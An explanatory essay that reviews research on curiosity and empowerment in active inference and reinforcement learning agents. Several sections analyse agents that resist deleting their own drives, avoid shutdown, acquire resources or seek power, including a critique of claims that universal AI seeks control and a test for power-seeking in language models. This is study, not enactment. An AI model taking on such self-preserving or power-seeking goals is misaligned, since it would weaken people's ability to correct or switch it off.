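As the two-door example showed, agents that minimise expected free energy will give up reward for useless information, such as whether the basement light is on, if their curiosity weight is large enough. This is better evidence of a value in the closed-loop agent than in the open-loop one, because only the closed-loop agent can tell that the information is useless. The open-loop agent is like a student who reads the whole book because they don't know which chapters the exam will cover. Their reading doesn't show that they love the subject.

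The rate at which an agent trades reward for information is more revealing, because an agent that wants information only for its use will value some nats more than others. To the reward maximiser in the same example, a nat from the perfect sign is worth 0.72 of a prize, a nat from the 75% sign 1.9 prizes, and a nat about the light nothing. Expected free energy adds the same amount, β, for each nat in all three cases. An agent that uses it would value learning about the light at the same rate even if you added to its world model the fact that the light will never matter to anything. This makes it hard to defend β as a rough estimate of what information is usually worth. Many skills include rough estimates, but a good estimate changes when the agent learns that it is wrong.

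For the third test, suppose the agent in the warm-room example could delete its information term before deciding where to go. It judges the edit by its current score, where lower is better. With the term, it will go and read the sign, which scores 0.511, and without the term it will stay in the warm room, which scores 0.916, so it keeps the term. An agent that cares only about its preferences would refuse the term if offered it, because it would score reading the sign at 1.204 and staying at 0.916. Ordinary active inference agents can't make such edits, but the thought experiment shows that the agent's own score gives it a reason to protect its curiosity. That reason disappears once it has read the sign, because it will then stay in the warm room with or without the term.

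Biehl and colleagues' work on exchangeable motives answers the fourth question for any given moment, because the drive can change while the agent's beliefs and methods of inference stay the same. The answer is less clear over a lifetime, because the drive affects what the agent observes. With a different drive, the dSprites agent that kept choosing "down" would probably have learned more about its other actions.

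The information term therefore looks like a value in a closed-loop agent. The open-loop agent is harder to classify, and there are also good arguments for treating curiosity in general as a capability.

### The case for calling it a capability

Exploring makes almost any goal easier for an agent to achieve. A robot that delivers parcels and one that cleans floors both need to know the layout of the building. Designers usually add curiosity to such robots to get the parcels delivered or the floors cleaned. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes expected free energy as implementing an "inductive bias", a built-in assumption that helps a system learn, but in the same sentence also calls it a general form of intrinsic motivation. The description is therefore consistent with curiosity being either a capability or a value.

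Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make a stronger case. They divide the value of an agent's situation into the value of the information it has collected and the value of being where it is. Common reinforcement learning algorithms don't properly estimate the first part, and a curiosity bonus can correct the estimate. On this account, when an agent gets stuck watching a noisy television, the bonus has overvalued information that is useless to the agent.

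Lidayan and colleagues also prove what form a bonus must take if it is never to change which behaviour is best. Let φ measure how desirable the agent's situation is, including what it has learned, and let γ be the discount factor. The bonus at each step must be

γφ(after) − φ(before)

This is called potential-based shaping. Any bonus that can't be written this way will make the wrong behaviour optimal in some environment.

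For example, let φ be minus the entropy of the agent's belief about the basement light, and let γ be 0.9. If the agent finds out about the light immediately, it receives a bonus of 0.693 on that step and nothing afterwards. If it never finds out, it receives 0.069 on every step, and the discounted total is also 0.693. The bonus therefore gives a perfect planner no reason to give up anything to learn about the light. An agent that is still learning the long-run results of its actions may notice only that looking earns 0.693 on the next step instead of 0.069, which encourages it to look.

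Expected free energy instead gives the agent φ(after) − φ(before), which is 0.693 if the agent finds out and 0 if it doesn't. Lidayan and colleagues point out that information gain has the potential-based form when γ is 1. But if the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the last φ doesn't cancel, and an agent that ends up knowing more still gets a higher total. So a curiosity bonus can be purely a capability in their sense, but the information term in expected free energy isn't.

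### Whether the drive fades

Another argument for calling curiosity a capability is that it fades once the agent has learned what it needs to know. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero as an agent becomes certain how its environment works and what is rewarding. They recommend these bonuses partly because a persistent bonus can permanently bias an agent away from its task.

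If something doesn't change, an agent's initial uncertainty about it limits the total the agent can expect to learn, as in the example of the door that could lead to either the staircase or the cupboard.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) illustrates this limit with a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it can choose an inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or a play mode, which shows random digits and colours. The agent's initial uncertainty about the alarm is 2 bits (1.386 nats). It eventually collects all of this information in either mode, because it either hears the alarm or grows ever more confident that there won't be one. An agent that cared only about the total information it gains over its lifetime would therefore have no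 reason to inspect the machine, but one that discounts the future at all will inspect it to learn sooner.

The limit doesn't apply to every way of rewarding an agent for learning. Viteri and colleagues compare revealing four yes-or-no facts at once with revealing only three of them, one at a time. The first gives 4 bits of information gain and the second gives 3. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent prefers the option that teaches it less.

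Even with information gain, how soon curiosity fades depends on what there is to learn:

| What the agent doesn't know | Information it can expect to collect |
|---|---|
| Whether a light is on | 0.693 nats in total |
| Whether each of a thousand independent lights is on | 693 nats in total |
| When the alarm will ring, if ever | 1.386 nats in total |
| Where a parcel is, if people move it to the other room one time in five | About 0.5 nats per check, without limit |

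The thousand lights show that a limited drive can still last a long time. Caron and colleagues' result doesn't cover the parcel, because it concerns learning an environment's rules, not its current state. An agent that can think of new possibilities also gives itself more to learn.

Lidayan and colleagues tested what happens when a bonus doesn't run out. Their agent faced 100 levers, and only one gave a reward. With a bonus based on how many different levers it had tried, the agent explored more and then settled on the rewarding lever. With a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, it kept leaving that lever to pull others, so it got less real reward. They prove that a potential-based bonus eventually has almost no effect on which behaviour is best if φ is bounded and never decreases. They count information gain as an example, but an agent's certainty can decrease. For example, an agent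 that is 90% sure the prize is behind the east door becomes less certain when it sees a sign that reads "west". Its certainty about a fixed fact increases only on average, so information gain doesn't strictly satisfy the condition.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that novelty bonuses typically shrink as an agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, but they can still lead it to favour novelty over completing its task.

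Even if curiosity fades, that wouldn't make it a capability. Someone who wants to visit every country will stop once they have, but that doesn't mean they wanted it as a means to something else. If curiosity were purely a means, it would stop when the agent had no use for further information, but the information term stops only when the agent expects to learn nothing more.

### Getting the benefits of curiosity without the drive

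Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that an AI can do everything useful that curiosity makes people do without being curious. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse: curiosity as something we value for its own sake, as an evolved drive, and as a set of behaviours useful for understanding the world. A capable AI probably needs the behaviours, such as noticing surprises and investigating until it can explain them, but it doesn't follow that it will have the drive or value learning for its own sake. Soares compares this to survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid trucks even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it.

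*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to the institute's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI can estimate how useful a piece of information would be and investigate when the expected benefit justifies the effort. Some benefits are impossible to foresee, as when a curious person digs up an odd patch of dirt and finds treasure, but an AI can notice that investigating odd things has often been useful and adopt a policy of doing so when it takes little effort. It can then improve the policy much faster than evolution could adjust human curiosity. In the essay's view, such an AI would have no more reason to give itself a love of discovery than you have to take a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. You already open car doors when you need to, and the pill might make you worse at buying groceries.

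A comment under Soares's post argues that individual agents might not need to do anything that looks like curiosity. In a fleet of robots that share what they learn, each robot could commit to one theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed. The fleet would explore efficiently, though each robot would behave more like a fanatic than a curious person. The comment also notes that an ideal planner "places zero intrinsic value on information", even if its behaviour sometimes looks curious. This is also true of the closed-loop reward maximiser in the two-door example.

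These arguments make a good case that a capable agent doesn't need to value information for its own sake, but they don't show that agents which already do will stop. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. However, an agent that minimises expected free energy would have a reason to keep the drive. In another of the essay's examples, an AI that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes refuses to turn itself into a happiness seeker, because there would then be fewer cubes. Similarly, the agent in the warm room refuses to delete its information term, because it would then learn less. The essay allows for this, since it expects the replacement only if the AI doesn't already prefer its existing way of pursuing information.

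### Drives during and after training

An agent already has to know a good deal to calculate what is worth learning. Another commenter on Soares's post objects that although a superintelligence could plan to behave curiously, something has to make it superintelligent first.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, gives a more detailed version of this objection in *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026). He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a much smaller part that contains our innate drives and, among other things, sends reward signals to the larger part. He lists curiosity among the few drives that general intelligence may require, but thinks an AI could be intelligent without the drives behind love or guilt.

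Byrnes argues that an AI needs a curiosity drive early in training because it doesn't yet know anything about the world or itself. Even with that drive, the AI might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds unless another drive makes it pay attention to people or technology. Later, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell will seek out surprises because it has learned that doing so helps. Byrnes thinks designers could probably turn the innate drive off at that stage. So curiosity would work as a value early in training, although the designers included it to produce a capability.

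How completely designers could turn off an AI's curiosity depends on how they built the AI. In an active inference agent with an explicit score, setting β, the weight on the information bonus, to zero removes the bonus immediately. But if designers train a neural network with a curiosity bonus, the bonus influences what the network learns to pursue. Switching it off later prevents further influence but doesn't undo what the network has already learned.

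*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers tested the agents with more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys, most of which were no longer useful. They were still good at collecting keys, but they were pursuing the wrong goal.

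Richard Ngo uses the term "convergent final goals" for goals, such as curiosity, that are useful in so many kinds of training that many different agents may come to pursue them for their own sake. The *AI Goals Forecast*, part of AI 2027's detailed scenario of how AI might develop, includes knowledge among the goals that an AI could pick up in training because they are broadly useful. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* also allows that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own desires related to information.

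The experiment with the keys shows that a means can become an end, but not how likely this is to happen with curiosity. The change would also be hard to notice without a test like the sign about the basement light, because as long as learning remains useful, an AI that explores only as a means will behave much like one that values exploring for its own sake.

### Whether active inference has desires at all

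Asking whether curiosity is a value assumes that an agent's values are separate from its beliefs. Many philosophers accept this distinction and call it "Humean", after David Hume. You should change your beliefs if they don't match the world, whereas you have a reason to change the world if it doesn't match your desires. On the Humean view, beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and as David Lewis put it, "Any values can go with any credences." The fourth test relies on the same idea.

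Active inference grew out of predictive processing, a theory of the brain that seemed to eliminate this distinction. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it true. A hungry rat presses a lever for food because it predicts that it won't be hungry. Some supporters therefore claim that goals and desires are just predictions.

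The philosopher Colin Klein objected in 2018 that predictions don't motivate anyone to act, and in 2020 he added a problem about learning. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain the learning problem using the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To make a thirsty animal drink, this prediction has to withstand evidence against it. Otherwise, an animal that had gone a long time without water could conclude that it doesn't drink when thirsty. But if the animal learns that the water is contaminated, it needs to revise the prediction. A Humean can say that the animal's desires change while most of its beliefs stay the same.

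Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that a single state can't represent both that your hand is by your side and that you want it to be holding a mug. Predictive processing tries to avoid this problem by assuming that the brain gives less weight to what it senses about a movement until the movement is complete. But people can watch their hand and correct it as they reach for something. Yon and colleagues also point out that some people with addictions expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. The philosopher Andy Clark, defending the theory, replies that desires are predictions of what we would observe if we acted, and that they differ in strength and timescale.

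Defenders can also answer by pointing to expected free energy. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in 2022 that some of its terms play the role of desires, so a theory written in the language of beliefs can still describe an agent that wants things. Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from how researchers build these agents. The usual design stores the world model in two tables of probabilities, A and B, and the preferences in a third, C, so an agent can learn that everything around it is blue and still want to see red. Researchers often call the contents of C "prior beliefs", but in this literature any probability distribution counts as a belief.

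A separate table isn't enough if the agent updates it in the same way as its beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss a method by Sajid and others in which an agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. In one simulation, the agent ran into obstacles more often than it reached the goal, so it came to prefer the obstacles. They compare the agent to a diner who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes and concludes that spaghetti is their favourite.

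Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer seem to be right that an agent has something like desires when the designer writes its preferences by hand, as in most active inference agents. But this doesn't explain the information term. Junker and colleagues explain the pursuit of preferred outcomes by beliefs and desires together, while they explain information seeking only by the agent's beliefs about how uncertain it would be. On the Humean view, beliefs alone can't be enough. An agent with flat preferences shouldn't open a door just because it knows it would learn a lot by doing so, but it does. Something must be playing the role of a desire for information, and it is in the formula that combines A, B and C into a score, not in A, B or C themselves.

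What an agent wants to investigate changes whenever its world model does, but this doesn't distinguish curiosity from desires, because many ordinary desires also depend on beliefs. A stamp collector's beliefs about which stamps are rare determine which ones they want to buy, but the wish to own rare stamps isn't itself a belief.

### What this means for controlling the two separately

A designer who examines only the agent's beliefs and preferences can miss its desire for information, because that desire is in the formula. *Active inference*, a 2026 paper on assessing agency in AI systems, attributes unexpected behaviour in an active inference agent to wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect assumptions in its model, and not to the decision rule, because the agent always minimises expected free energy. But the parcel robot with flat preferences can keep opening doors without any of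 these three causes. The designer also has to look at the information term and its weight.

Editing the preferences can outweigh the information term without removing it. Suppose the locked office contains one of eight equally likely things, so that looking inside would give the robot 2.08 nats. The designer wants to keep the robot out and makes the log preference for every outcome inside the office 2.5 lower than for staying outside. With β equal to 1, this works. Then somebody improves the world model so that it distinguishes sixteen possible things. Looking inside is now worth 2.77 nats, and the robot goes in. (If the designer had fixed the total probability of being in the office, splitting it among sixteen outcomes instead of eight would have lowered each log preference by 0.693 and cancelled the extra curiosity.)

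Ngo and colleagues describe a related problem with agents that plan using a learned world model and a separate learned reward model. Improving the world model usually makes such an agent more competent, but if the reward model is wrong, the agent also becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Improving the planner can change the role of the information term. In the two-door example, the term is partly a planning aid while the agent plans open-loop. If an engineer switches the agent to closed-loop planning and changes nothing else, the term becomes only a goal, and removing it no longer lowers the agent's expected reward.

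## Empowerment and the drive to keep options open

Curiosity gives the parcel robot a reason to look inside the locked office, and a drive for control would also give it a reason to want the key, which would let it reach more places later. The usual measure of such control is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a goal that would suit any animal or robot. Bacteria seek sugar, chimpanzees seek status and people seek money, and getting these things gives each of them more options.

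### How to calculate empowerment

Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's action A, or a sequence of actions, and what the agent senses afterwards, S′:

empowerment = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. The first entropy measures how varied the results can be, and the second measures how unpredictable they remain once you know the action.

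Suppose an agent has a device with four buttons and a screen that can show four pictures. If each button brings up its own picture, pressing the buttons equally often produces 1.386 nats (2 bits) of variety. All of it is predictable from the button, so the agent's empowerment is 1.386 nats. If all four buttons bring up the same picture, there is no variety and empowerment is zero. If every button brings up a picture at random, the variety is again 1.386 nats, but the agent can't choose which picture appears. Knowing the button leaves all 1.386 nats unpredictable, so empowerment is 1.386 − 1.386 = 0.

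The maximum matters when some actions are redundant. If three buttons show one picture and the fourth shows another, pressing them equally often gives 0.562 nats. Pressing the fourth button half the time gives 0.693, so that is the agent's empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that empowerment measures how an agent could affect the world, and that an agent seeking empowerment doesn't act out the pattern that achieves the maximum. Instead, it calculates the empowerment of each situation it could reach and heads for the one where it is highest.

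The score also depends on whether the agent can react to events. Suppose a lamp comes on or stays off at random, and the agent can then flip it. If the agent has to decide in advance whether to flip the lamp, it has no influence on the lamp's final state, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. If it can look first, it can choose the final state, so its closed-loop empowerment is 0.693 nats. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version to measure a person's influence when a robot is acting in the same place.

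An agent's influence adds to its empowerment only if the agent can perceive the effect. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but has no sensor for the box's position, so pushing it adds nothing. The influence doesn't have to be useful, however. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash of light. If evolution favoured empowerment, the creature would keep both its eyes and its flash, whether or not the flash was useful. An agent that seeks empowerment should therefore want a switch for the basement light for much the same reason that a curious agent wants to know whether the light is on.

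### The control room and the library

In a control room where the agent knows what every button does, it can have a great deal of empowerment and nothing to learn. In a library where pages scroll across a screen at a fixed pace and each page settles a yes-or-no question, the agent expects to gain 0.693 nats per page, but its empowerment is zero because it can't affect what appears. An ordinary library would offer some empowerment, because the agent could choose which book to read. A curious agent would choose the library with the scrolling pages over the control room, while an agent that wanted control would do the opposite.

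*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines plasticity as an agent's capacity to be shaped by what it observes. It proves that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and that plasticity can be in tension with the agent's own empowerment.

Curiosity and control also help each other. Suppose each of the four buttons produces a different picture, but the agent does not know which. It then expects every picture with a probability of one quarter whichever button it presses, and calculates its empowerment as zero when it is really 1.386. *Active inference*, the 2026 paper on assessing agency in AI systems, calls the agent's own figure subjective empowerment and the true figure objective empowerment. An agent that tried the buttons out of curiosity would learn which picture each one produces, and its subjective empowerment would soon rise to match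 the objective figure. In Gruaz and colleagues' mazes, the agents that sought only empowerment did badly because they had no such reason to try unfamiliar actions.

According to the 2026 paper, an agent that minimises expected free energy gains empowerment anyway, so nobody needs to add it. The evidence is a small maze with cheese in one arm, a shock in the other and a cue that shows which is which. At the start the two arms look alike to the agent, so it effectively has two options, and its empowerment is 0.693 nats. Once it enters an arm it can't leave, so its empowerment there is zero. After visiting the cue it can tell all three of its actions apart, and its empowerment rises to 1.099 nats.

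This shows that curiosity can produce control, although the result depends on the maze's setup. In the standard version, the agent also observes its own location, so every action already leads to different observations and the cue adds no empowerment. After visiting the cue, the agent walks into the arm with the cheese, where its empowerment is permanently zero, even though an agent that wanted control for its own sake would stay by the cue.

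### Whether expected free energy contains the drive

The risk form of expected free energy looks like a more direct source of the drive. If the agent prefers all four pictures equally, risk is 1.386 minus the entropy of its forecast over them, so a plan scores better when its forecast outcomes are more spread out. Da Costa and colleagues described a similar preference, for plans that leave future states uncertain, as keeping options open. But G is calculated for one plan at a time, so it favors a spread of outcomes within that plan.

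| Device | Empowerment (nats) | Information gain from pressing a button | G for pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button shows its own picture | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| All buttons show the same picture | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Every button shows a random picture | 0 | 1.386 | 0 |

The agent prefers the random buttons, which give it no control, and is indifferent between the other two devices, although only one of them offers a choice. An agent that forecasts a spread of outcomes under a fixed plan is uncertain about what will happen, which is different from having options that let it decide.

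*Sophisticated Inference* nevertheless claims in an appendix that empowerment is a special case of active inference. The claim is about the generalised free energy, which scores both the plans and how the agent distributes its choices among them. The paper expresses this quantity as the average risk of the plans minus the mutual information between plans and the states they lead to, and concludes that minimising it maximises empowerment.

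But the average risk contains the same mutual information with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. If the agent presses the buttons of the first device equally often, its average risk and the mutual information are both 1.386, and the total is zero. With the random buttons, both are zero, so the total is again zero. After the cancellation, the total depends only on how far the overall mix of outcomes is from the preferred mix, regardless of whether the agent or chance determined the outcomes. Consistent with this, an earlier result in the same appendix shows that plans and outcomes become independent when the free energy reaches its lower limit, so the mutual information between them is zero.

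The appendix restricts its claim to cases where all plans are equally risky. In those cases the mutual information does affect the agent's choices, and the agent can seem to be keeping its options open. Suppose a left turn leads to one room, a right turn leads to three, and the agent prefers all four rooms equally. If it samples its plans with the usual exponential weighting, it turns right three times in four. But it would turn right just as often if that turn took it to one of the three rooms at random.

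### One family of drives

Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* draws a looser connection, treating several drives as ways of seeking as much variety as possible within some constraint. An agent that seeks empowerment pursues varied results, provided that its actions determine them. An active inference agent keeps its expected range of states as broad as it can, provided that its observations fit its model, including its preferences.

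A third drive, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards variety in future actions and states without any stated constraint. Its supporters point out that agents with this drive still avoid death, since a dead agent can't vary its actions. Kiefer replies that this works because the simulations treat death as a state in which nothing ever changes. A real body becomes more disordered when it dies, so an agent that wanted only entropy should find death attractive. On Kiefer's account, the agent avoids death because of a constraint hidden in the model, which assumes a lasting division between the agent and its surroundings.

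An identity from information theory makes the kinship between curiosity and empowerment exact. If an agent distributes its choices among plans in some fixed way, and its plans affect what it observes only through the state of the world, then

variety of observations − noise = control + learning

Control here is the mutual information between plans and observations, and learning is the expected information gain once the agent has settled on a plan. The device whose buttons each have their own picture and the device with random buttons both offer 1.386 nats of variety, but it is all control in the first and all learning in the second. This supports Kiefer's view that the two drives belong together, but it also shows that for a given amount of variety, more of one means less of the other. The epistemic term in expected free energy includes only learning.

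Kiefer goes further and derives drives for both learning and control from empowerment alone, but the derivation contains a slip. Kiefer writes the mutual information as the entropy of the plans minus the entropy of the observations given the plan. The first term should be the entropy of the observations, as in identities Kiefer gives earlier. With the slip, four buttons that all show the same picture are assigned 1.386 nats of control instead of zero.

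The generalised free energy has a related weakness. Kiefer rightly points out that it rewards entropy in the agent's choice of plans, which G alone does not. But that entropy is measured over plans, so plans that lead to the same result still count separately. If the right turn led to three doors into the same room, the agent would still turn right three times in four.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated the three drives in the same five-by-five grid, with food in two opposite corners. The agent loses energy with every step and can't move once it runs out. Food comes and goes, and the agent can tell whether a corner has any only by standing there. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy.

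It settled beside one food source, and so did the agent that sought empowerment. The maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between the two sources, making 13.3 trips per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent tuned to act about as randomly and live about as long. When its energy was low, the maximum occupancy agent went fairly directly to food, although its objective doesn't include food or survival.

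Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe empowerment as qualitatively similar to active inference here, but the two agents stayed put for different reasons. The active inference agent stayed where risk and ambiguity were lowest. The empowerment agent planned only five steps ahead, too few to reach the second food source, which was eight steps away. Their similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that they share a drive.

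### The argument that universal AI seeks power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the stronger claim that an agent may seek power directly, out of empowerment and curiosity, as well as because power helps it get reward. They study AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A more practical relative, Self-AIXI, replaces the exhaustive search with predictions of its own behaviour.

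Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Add a penalty to Self-AIXI's objective, λ · D(π\*‖ζ), which measures how far the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, ζ, is from the best possible policy, π\*.
2. Engineers usually can't calculate empowerment exactly, so they estimate it from below by training a model to guess which actions led to a given result. The better the guesses, the closer the estimate comes to the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the shortfall with the divergence in the penalty, so that estimate = empowerment − D(π\*‖ζ).
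3. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π\*, the penalty disappears and the estimate rises to its maximum.
4. The estimate also appears in a formula for free energy, once its sign is reversed. The agent's curiosity and its pursuit of empowerment are therefore two sides of the same process.
5. A universal AI will therefore seek out situations that give it more control.

Hayashi and Takahashi added the penalty themselves, and setting λ to zero restores the original Self-AIXI. The argument's last two steps have bigger problems.

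In step 4, they split free energy into a prediction error and a "regularisation" term, then turn the second term "upside down" to get a quantity for the agent to maximise. The second term corresponds to complexity in variational free energy, so reversing it gives the agent a new aim, just as the change of sign between the free energy of the future and G did.

The derivation starts from a free energy that measures the divergence between what happens and what the agent's model predicts, so it is zero for any agent whose model is perfect. This is true whether the agent is modelling the four useful buttons or four buttons that all do the same thing. Minimising this free energy therefore can't give the agent a reason to prefer the useful ones.

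Step 5 is mistaken because improving an estimate of empowerment doesn't increase the empowerment itself. Suppose the agent is at the device whose buttons each have their own picture, and on seeing a picture it gives the right button a probability of 0.7. Its estimate of its empowerment is then 1.030 nats. With practice the probability rises to 1 and the estimate to 1.386, although the buttons work exactly as they did before. An agent in a cell with a single button can also learn everything about that button, and its estimate will then correctly be zero. Both agents have maximised variational empowerment in Hayashi and Takahashi's sense, but doing so has given the agent in the cell no reason to leave.

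For the agent to leave the cell, its objective would have to compare the empowerment of different situations. Self-AIXI's objective contains only expected reward and the penalty, and the penalty vanishes everywhere once the agent has learned the best policy. Hayashi and Takahashi connect this objective to empowerment by observing that maximising reward often requires an agent to seek control. That may well be true, but it is the familiar argument that power is useful, which they set out to go beyond.

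The derivation also uses the reward-maximising policy in place of the action pattern that defines empowerment, and the two can be very different. If one of the four pictures brings a reward, the best policy is to always press the same button, so the mutual information between its actions and the results is zero.

Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent choosing between two regions with equal short-term reward, one of which offers more actions and more to discover. An agent with a bonus for empowerment would choose that region even if the extra control never brought it any reward. This is a good reason to be careful with such bonuses, but it doesn't show that every universal agent has one.

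*Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a forum post explaining the paper, suggests that an AI devoted purely to science might try to secure more laboratory equipment and computing power. This is plausible even without the mathematics, because experiments need equipment. Such an AI would seek control as a means to knowledge.

### Sorting the instrumental goals

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) proposes that curiosity and empowerment together account for the goals that safety researchers expect many kinds of agent to share. Kapelko assigns six of these goals to the two drives.

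| Instrumental goal | Drive that Kapelko assigns |
|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | Empowerment |
| Acquiring resources | Empowerment |
| Improving itself | Either one |
| Perfecting technology | Either one |
| Preventing counterfeit utility | Either one |
| Self-preservation | Both |

A derivation would start from a formula for each drive and show that an agent following it pursues the goal. This is easy for some goals, such as avoiding shutdown. If switching off the agent in the control room leaves it with no options, its empowerment falls from 1.386 to zero, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to avoid being switched off. The derivation is less clear for acquiring resources. A key that lets a robot reach any of four rooms instead of one raises the robot's empowerment from zero to 1.386, but a second copy adds nothing. So an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to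 acquire only resources that make new results possible within the time it plans for.

Kapelko doesn't make calculations like these, and the table classifies goals by resemblance. Almost anything an agent does will affect what it knows or what it can do, so nearly any goal can fit under one of these two broad headings, and half the entries fit under either. The classification is difficult to justify for preventing counterfeit utility, which means that the agent avoids fooling itself into registering a success it hasn't achieved. That presupposes a standard of success, which neither formula contains. Kapelko concedes that there is no precise list of instrumental goals and that others might not fit.

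The formula behind the table also has problems. Kapelko defines an agent as a system that minimises a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and any further goals that emerge inside it. Taken literally, with positive weights, such an agent would seek as little empowerment as possible. It would also avoid prediction error, which is the formula's curiosity term, although the paper describes curiosity as seeking out places where the agent predicts badly. Even with the signs corrected, rewarding prediction error would draw the agent to unpredictable noise such as television static. The table therefore doesn't show that an agent minimising expected free energy would pursue these goals.

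### Built in, added or learned

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a capability, a measure of what an agent could do in its surroundings. Wanting more empowerment is a value, and an agent can have a lot of empowerment without wanting any.

Standard expected free energy has no built-in drive for empowerment. Its information term can lead an agent to gain control while it is learning, and a designer can write preferences that make the agent avoid helplessness, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did by giving their agent a preference against running out of energy. In both cases the agent may give up control once it has learned all it can, or when doing so lets it reach something it prefers, like the agent that walked into the trap for the cheese.

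Other agents seek control because a designer added it to their objective. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) approximates empowerment with a neural network and uses it as a motive to explore. Biehl and colleagues showed that empowerment can replace expected free energy in an otherwise unchanged agent.

An agent can also learn to seek control as a means to another goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek and earned points only for staying hidden or finding the hiders. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barricades, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. The objective had no term for blocks or ramps that a designer could remove. How far this tendency extends to more capable agents is disputed, and *Instrumental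 convergence and power-seeking* (2026) critically reviews the arguments.

When nobody can read an agent's objective, a test of whether it values control for its own sake has to offer control it has no use for. A reliable switch for the basement light adds up to 0.693 nats of empowerment, and only an agent that values control for its own sake would give up reward to have it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. One of its tests has a model say how it would behave towards power in situations with no obvious task, and another measures whether the model pursues power while working on a task it has been given. The first is closer to the basement switch, although a model might still choose power there because it expects to need it later.

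## What an information-seeking agent has reason to do

An agent that wants only to learn values control just as a means of learning. It may want keys, electricity and the chance to interfere with people, because each can bring it observations it would otherwise miss. How much it will do to get them depends on what it already knows, how far ahead it plans, and any preferences that weigh against doing so.

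### Agents that want only to learn

The simplest case is an agent whose only preference is to gain information. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed one based on AIXI, Hutter's idealised reward maximiser. AIXI depends on a teacher for rewards, but Orseau's agent needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world completely. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that knowledge-seeking agents differ from AIXI only in what they value.

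An agent of this kind keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each one a weight. To forecast an observation, it averages the hypotheses' predictions by weight. There are two main versions:

- the entropy-seeking agent values surprise, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what it then observed;
- the information-seeking agent values the drop in the entropy of its weights.

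Suppose a box contains one of four objects, all equally likely. When the agent opens the box, it sees an object to which it had given a probability of one quarter, so its surprise is 1.386 nats. Its uncertainty about the box falls by the same amount, so opening the box has the same value under both versions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two definitions coincide whenever the world is deterministic, because only the agent's ignorance can then make an observation surprising.

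The entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents behave differently when the environment is partly random. The entropy-seeking agent values noise, as any agent that seeks surprise does. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau conceded that the 2011 agent had this fault and might never stop watching a detuned television. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduces the information-seeking agent to correct the fault, and shows that this agent doesn't mistake noise for information and even learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

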